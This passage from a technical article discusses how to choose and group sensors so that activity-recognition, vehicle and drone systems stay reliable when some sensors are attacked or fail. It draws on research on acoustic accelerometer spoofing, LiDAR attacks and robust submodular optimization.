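Steps 2 and 3 keep the cost down, since protecting every pair of classes against every possible attack could take a great many sensors.

The researchers proposed this loop but did not test it by adding a sensor to their system and measuring the result. They left a demonstration against sophisticated attacks to future work. They also gave no value for the threshold and no rule for choosing the new sensor.

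A system that passes the loop with single groups removed still works when any one group is lost, as long as the lost group is identified. To correct false readings from one unidentified group, it has to work with any two groups removed, so the designer would have to repeat step 4 for every pair of groups.

### A second ankle device or a different sensor

The ankle device has a criticality of 0.91 for walking and climbing stairs. A chest-only model told these activities apart in 2022, so retraining the FRM is a cheaper first step than adding a sensor. Another sensor may be worth considering if retraining fails and the chest and wrist devices can't separate the two activities.

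The designer could put a second device of the same model on the other ankle. If the first one's battery dies, the second still separates walking from climbing. But both devices run the same software, so step 3 puts them in one group. Removing that group leaves only the chest and wrist sensors, and the criticality is 0.91 again.

A different option is an air-pressure sensor from another manufacturer, worn on the belt. Air pressure near the ground falls by about 12 pascals per metre of height. Climbing 3 metres in a ten-second window therefore lowers the reading by about 36 pascals, while walking on level ground hardly changes it. The reading would also change in a lift, but the chest and wrist devices can detect that the wearer is standing still.

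| Group removed | Original system | With second ankle device | With pressure sensor |
|---|---|---|---|
| First ankle device | not separable | separable | separable |
| All devices of the ankle model | not separable | not separable | separable |
| Pressure sensor | – | – | separable |

The pressure sensor counts as a separate group only if an attacker can't reach it in the same way as the others. If all the devices send their data through one phone, an attacker who controls the phone controls all the data. The new system has only two groups that can distinguish walking from climbing, so neither can outvote the other.

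### When more sensors mean more risk

Kurniawan and colleagues point out that a system with more devices is more likely to contain a vulnerable one. Suppose an attacker compromises each group independently with a probability of 5%. The chance of at least one compromised group is then 14% with three groups and 23% with five. The system fails if more than k of its n groups fall, which has the probability

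P = Σ C(n, j) · 0.05^j · 0.95^(n − j), summed from j = k + 1 to n

If there is also a 1% chance that a single event, such as an attack on the shared phone, compromises every group at once, the total probability becomes 0.01 + 0.99 P.

| Groups | Compromised groups tolerated | Independent attacks only | With a 1% shared event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0.7% | 1.7% |
| 5 | 1 | 2.3% | 3.2% |
| 5 | 2 | 0.12% | 1.11% |
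| 7 | 3 | 0.02% | 1.02% |

Adding two sensor groups to the original three triples the risk from independent attacks if the system still tolerates the loss of only one group. The risk would stay at 0.7% if the classifier ignored the new groups, so the increase comes from relying on more sensors without tolerating more losses. If the new groups raise the tolerance to two, the risk from independent attacks falls to about a sixth of its original value.

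The shared event cancels most of that gain. It causes about 90% of the failures in the five-group system that tolerates losing two. Adding two more groups barely lowers the total failure rate, and adding even more can't bring it below 1%.

The 5% and 1% figures are illustrative. Assuming independence is also optimistic, because an attacker who has broken into one device will probably try the same method on every similar device.

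### Shared weaknesses in motion sensors

Sound can falsify a motion sensor's readings without access to its software. Trippel, Weisse and colleagues tested 20 accelerometer models from five manufacturers in *WALNUT* (2017). Each contains a tiny mass on springs that shifts when the sensor accelerates. Sound at the mass's resonant frequency also shifts it. For one model, that frequency was 2.9 kHz, well within human hearing.

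The sensor's circuits should filter out such a rapid vibration. In some models, a weak filter let it through, which produced a fluctuating false reading. In some, the amplifier cut off part of the signal, which produced a steady false reading. Fifteen of the 20 models were vulnerable to the first effect and 13 to the second. The researchers used a five-dollar speaker to add 3,000 false steps an hour to a Fitbit's count.

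An attacker can buy a device of the same model and search for the right frequency at home. If two units of one model respond alike, adding the second creates little extra work for the attacker. Adding a different model makes the attack harder. In their work on acoustic attacks on drones, Jang, Cho and colleagues (2023) note that the attacker has to tailor the sound to each sensor because internal structure differs by type, model and manufacturer.

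Buying from two manufacturers still doesn't guarantee that one of the sensors will resist the attack. If a designer picked two of the 20 tested models at random, there would be a 55% chance that both were vulnerable to the first effect. The attacker would then need two tones instead of one. A magnetometer without a moving mass avoids this attack, but a magnet can falsify its readings.

All three devices in the activity-recognition system contain an accelerometer. If features were grouped by sensor type, the accelerometer group would therefore contain nine of the 23 features, and removing it would leave the chest device with only its electrocardiogram.

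### Cars with one, two and three LiDAR units

Simulated attacks on cars show how much an extra sensor can help when the attacker reaches only one. In *Effects of Redundant LiDAR Sensors on Object Hiding Attacks* (2025), Lee, Flinchbaugh and colleagues equipped a virtual car with one, two or three LiDAR units of the same model and merged their points before detection. In 3,115 scenes, they attacked only the central unit. One attack moved up to 400 of an object's points to positions behind it, and the other erased a sector of up to 40 degrees.

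| Strongest attack on vehicles | Fall in success rate with two units | Fall in success rate with three units |
|---|---|---|
| Moving points | about 75% | about 83% |
| Erasing a sector | about 65% | about 83% |

The first additional unit provided most of the benefit, but the exact size of that benefit is uncertain because two of the measures conflict. During the point-moving attack, the detector found only about 30% of the vehicles with one unit, but more than 99% with two or three. The attack therefore can't have succeeded more than about 1% of the time with the extra units, yet a 75% reduction from its success rate with one unit should have left a much higher rate. The researchers may have counted detections differently for the two measures. Little can be learned from the pedestrian results, because the detector rarely found pedestrians even without an attack.

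Lee and colleagues did not attack two units at once. They expect that an attacker would need a separate device for every unit that can detect the object. But the units were the same model, and in the two-unit car they were 70 millimetres apart. They form a single group under the Osaka criteria, by both type and place, so the tests don't show what happens when the whole group fails.

Merging the points also helps against attacks that hide objects, because genuine points from the other units fill the gap. But if an attacker adds points to create a false object, merging keeps those points too.

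### Choosing for the worst removal

The choice of sensors can be written as an optimization problem. Let f(S) be the value of a set S of sensors, such as the number of class pairs it can separate. The designer can afford b sensors and wants the set that keeps the most value after the worst removal of k:

maximize, over sets S of at most b sensors, the minimum of f(S without Z) over all sets Z of at most k sensors in S

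The usual shortcut is a greedy search, which repeatedly adds the sensor that raises f the most. *Robust Submodular Maximization* (Bogunovic, Mitrović and colleagues, 2017) uses a three-sensor example to show how badly this search can perform. In a version of the example with class pairs, the designer can buy two of the three sensors. Sensor A separates ten pairs, B separates one other pair, and C separates nine of A's ten.

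| Sensors | Pairs separated | Pairs separated after the worst removal |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 11 | 1 |
| A and C | 10 | 9 |
| B and C | 10 | 1 |

The greedy search takes A first. It then takes B, because C adds nothing while A works. If an attacker removes A, only one pair remains separable, whereas choosing C instead of B would have preserved nine.

A simple change fixes this example. The algorithm in *Resilient Monotone Submodular Maximization* (Tzoumas, Gatsis and colleagues, 2017) first picks the k sensors with the highest individual values, then fills the remaining places greedily, ignoring the first k. With k = 1, it picks A, then compares B and C without A and picks C.

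### What the guarantees cover

Guarantees for such methods require f to be submodular, which means a sensor never adds more to a large set than to a smaller set within it. The number of separable pairs is submodular if a single sensor is enough to separate each pair. In the staircase-lamp example, f is not submodular because each switch sensor adds nothing until the other is present.

Accuracy isn't submodular either. Of the three independent 90% sensors described earlier, the second adds no accuracy but the third does. But each sensor adds less information than the one before, so a designer who wants a guarantee should score sets by information if the sensors' errors are independent within each class.

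Without removals, the greedy search reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or 63%, of the best possible value. Orlin, Schulz and Udwani (2015), in *Robust Monotone Submodular Function Maximization*, gave the first guarantees of a constant fraction of the best value under the worst removal. Their fast method guarantees 38.7% when b is large and k is much smaller than √b. Bogunovic and colleagues extended this guarantee to larger k, as long as k remains a small share of b. No efficient method can guarantee more than 63% unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

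The method of Tzoumas and colleagues has a guarantee for any k, but the strength of the guarantee depends on curvature, a number from 0 to 1. Curvature is 0 if no sensor can replace any part of another's contribution, and 1 if some sensor adds nothing once all the others are present. The guarantee is 100% at a curvature of 0 but falls to 0.63/(k + 1) at 1, which is 32% for one removal and 21% for two. A list of candidates that includes a perfect copy has a curvature of 1, so the guarantee is weakest where full redundancy is available. The result can still be much better than the guarantee, as it is for A, B and C.

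Orlin and colleagues also studied the case in which every sensor has an exact copy and the attacker removes one sensor. Copying only the first two greedy picks is enough to approach the 63% limit for large sets. If most of the value lies in the first picks, the copies protect it. If the value is spread out, losing one sensor removes little of it. This result applies to attacks only when each copy is in a different group from its original.

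For a few worn devices, a designer can find the best set exactly. Choosing five of twelve candidates gives 792 possible sets. Losing two of the five leaves three, and twelve candidates make only 220 trios. The designer can test each trio once and score every set by its worst trio. The same score shows whether the set can correct for one false device without knowing which one it is.

### Groups and unequal mistakes

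A real attack removes a whole group of sensors rather than an arbitrary k. The designer can treat the loss of each group as a separate scenario and maximize the value in the worst one. *Randomized Greedy Methods for Weak Submodular Sensor Selection with Robustness Considerations* (2024) addresses problems of this form with a limit on the sensors' total cost. *Structured Robust Submodular Maximization* (2017) allows a separate limit for each category, so a designer could cap the number of devices of one model or in one place. No method can guarantee a fixed share of the best value for every list of scenarios, but Bogunovic and colleagues describe an older algorithm that matches the best value if it can select more sensors.

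In *Robust Information Selection for Hypothesis Testing with Misclassification Penalties*, Bhargav, Sundaram and Ghasemi (2025) account for the importance of each class pair, as step 2 of the Osaka loop requires, by having the designer assign a penalty to each mistake. In a surveillance system, mistaking a drone for a bird might carry a higher penalty than the reverse. They choose sensors to minimize the sum, over the true classes, of the largest penalty that remains for each class after the most harmful removal of sensors.

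This score can mislead a greedy search. Suppose someone is walking, and the penalty is 0.6 for reporting climbing and 0.4 for reporting cycling. A sensor that rules out only cycling gets no credit at first because it doesn't lower the worst penalty. Once another sensor has ruled out climbing, the cycling sensor lowers the worst penalty from 0.4 to zero. Bhargav and colleagues therefore also use the total of the penalties for all the classes that remain possible. The cycling sensor then gets credit for 0.4 no matter when the designer adds it, and the method has a stronger guarantee.

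The model assumes unlimited measurements, so even a tiny difference between two classes eventually separates them. A classifier given ten seconds of data needs a stricter test of whether two classes can be separated.

White, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Optimal Experimental Design Accounting for Sensor Failure*, plan for accidental failures. They placed accelerometers on a model structure within a fixed budget, choosing from 267 combinations of position and direction. One version of their method multiplies each sensor's contribution by its probability of surviving the test, and another averages over a list of failures. The resulting designs shared many positions with ordinary designs but did better on average when sensors failed. They note that a designer could minimize the worst loss instead of the average.

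### Feature selection that discards redundancy

Standard feature selection often removes the overlap that a robust system needs. A common method, mRMR (minimum redundancy, maximum relevance), scores a candidate by the information it provides about the class, minus the average information it shares with the features already chosen. Suppose there are two equally common classes and the designer already has a sensor that is right 90% of the time:

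| Candidate, on a separate device | Information about the class (bits) | Information shared with first sensor (bits) | mRMR score | Accuracy if the first sensor is lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | 0.53 | 1.00 | −0.47 | 90% |
| 90% sensor, independent errors | 0.53 | 0.32 | 0.21 | 90% |
| 60% sensor, independent errors | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 60% |

The method sensibly ranks the independent 90% sensor highest. But it ranks the exact copy below a sensor that is barely better than chance, even though the copy would preserve the system's full accuracy.

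Sparsity penalties can have a similar effect. An ℓ₀ penalty increases with the number of features in use, so it favours keeping only one of two identical sensors. An ℓ₁ penalty increases with the total absolute size of the weights. It is the same for weights of 1 and 0 as for ½ and ½, so it does not favour using both sensors. If one sensor's signal is slightly stronger, the fit with the smallest penalty uses that sensor alone. Training with random deletions instead favours the equal split.

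Engineers at Bosch had this problem with data from vehicle fuel systems. In *Building robust prediction models for defective sensor data using Artificial Neural Networks*, Shekar, Rebelo de Sá and colleagues (2018) report that several standard algorithms relied on much the same small subset of the signals, so their predictions become unreliable if a sensor in that subset sticks at zero. The team instead trained a neural network on all 149 signals, with random ones set to zero.

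### Redundancy from physical relations

Physical laws link different measurements, so one sensor can sometimes check another of a different kind. An accelerometer at rest shows which way is down. A gyroscope can show the same thing if a program adds up the rotations it measures from a known starting orientation. On a drone, the propeller speeds determine the thrust, so a program can estimate acceleration without using the accelerometer.

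*Fault-tolerant sensor fusion architecture for UAV attitude estimation* describes a drone that combines both kinds of redundancy. It has three inertial units, each with accelerometers and gyroscopes, and a mathematical model of the aircraft provides a fourth estimate of its orientation. The system takes a weighted average of the four estimates, giving less weight to those that disagree with the rest.

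A designer should still count sensor groups rather than estimates. If a system takes a vote among sensor A, sensor B and an estimate calculated from B, an attacker who controls B controls two of the three votes. Similarly, the gyroscope on the ankle device can expose an acoustic attack on its accelerometer, but not an attack on the software that reports both sensors' readings.

Physical relations can also reduce the harm from a false reading. *Plant Equivalent Controller Realizations for Attack-Resilient Cyber-Physical Systems* (Huisman, Lefeber and colleagues, 2025) simulates a controller for four connected water tanks. The equations for the tanks allow many controllers that behave identically in normal operation but respond differently to false readings. For each version, the researchers calculated a region containing every state an attacker could cause without triggering an alarm, and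 chose the version with the smallest region.

This requires no new hardware, but the untouched sensors must provide enough information to keep the estimate of the tanks' state from drifting without limit. The method also needs accurate equations. Nobody has comparable equations for how a person's wrist moves when an ankle does, so an activity classifier has to learn such relations from recordings.

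### Money, power and upkeep

If all the readings are genuine, an extra sensor can't make an ideal estimate worse. *On the Effects and Optimal Design of Redundant Sensors* (Ren, Duan and colleagues, 2023) proves this for the Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a changing state from noisy measurements. The reasons to stop adding sensors are therefore cost and the risk of false readings.

Small devices have little room for spare sensors. Analog Devices' *Game of Drones* (2026) reports that advanced drones, despite strict limits on size, weight and power, are adopting two or three inertial units with voting, as in crewed aircraft. The company sells such units, so it has a commercial interest in the trend.

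Wearers also have to charge worn devices, so each extra device is one more that may be flat on a given day. A flat device leaves the system with less redundancy in an attack. Some designers save power by switching redundant sensors off, but Ren, Duan and colleagues warn that this can be fatal in safety-critical systems if a key sensor fails. A switched-off sensor can still replace one that the operator has already removed, but it can't help detect an attack because it provides no readings to compare.

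Using devices from two manufacturers adds upkeep because they need two sets of security updates, and a neglected device may become the easiest one to attack. Separating the existing devices may therefore be a better investment than buying more. In the risk table above, eliminating the shared event lowers the three-group system's risk from 1.7% to 0.7%, while adding two groups and tolerating a second compromise lowers it only to 1.1%.
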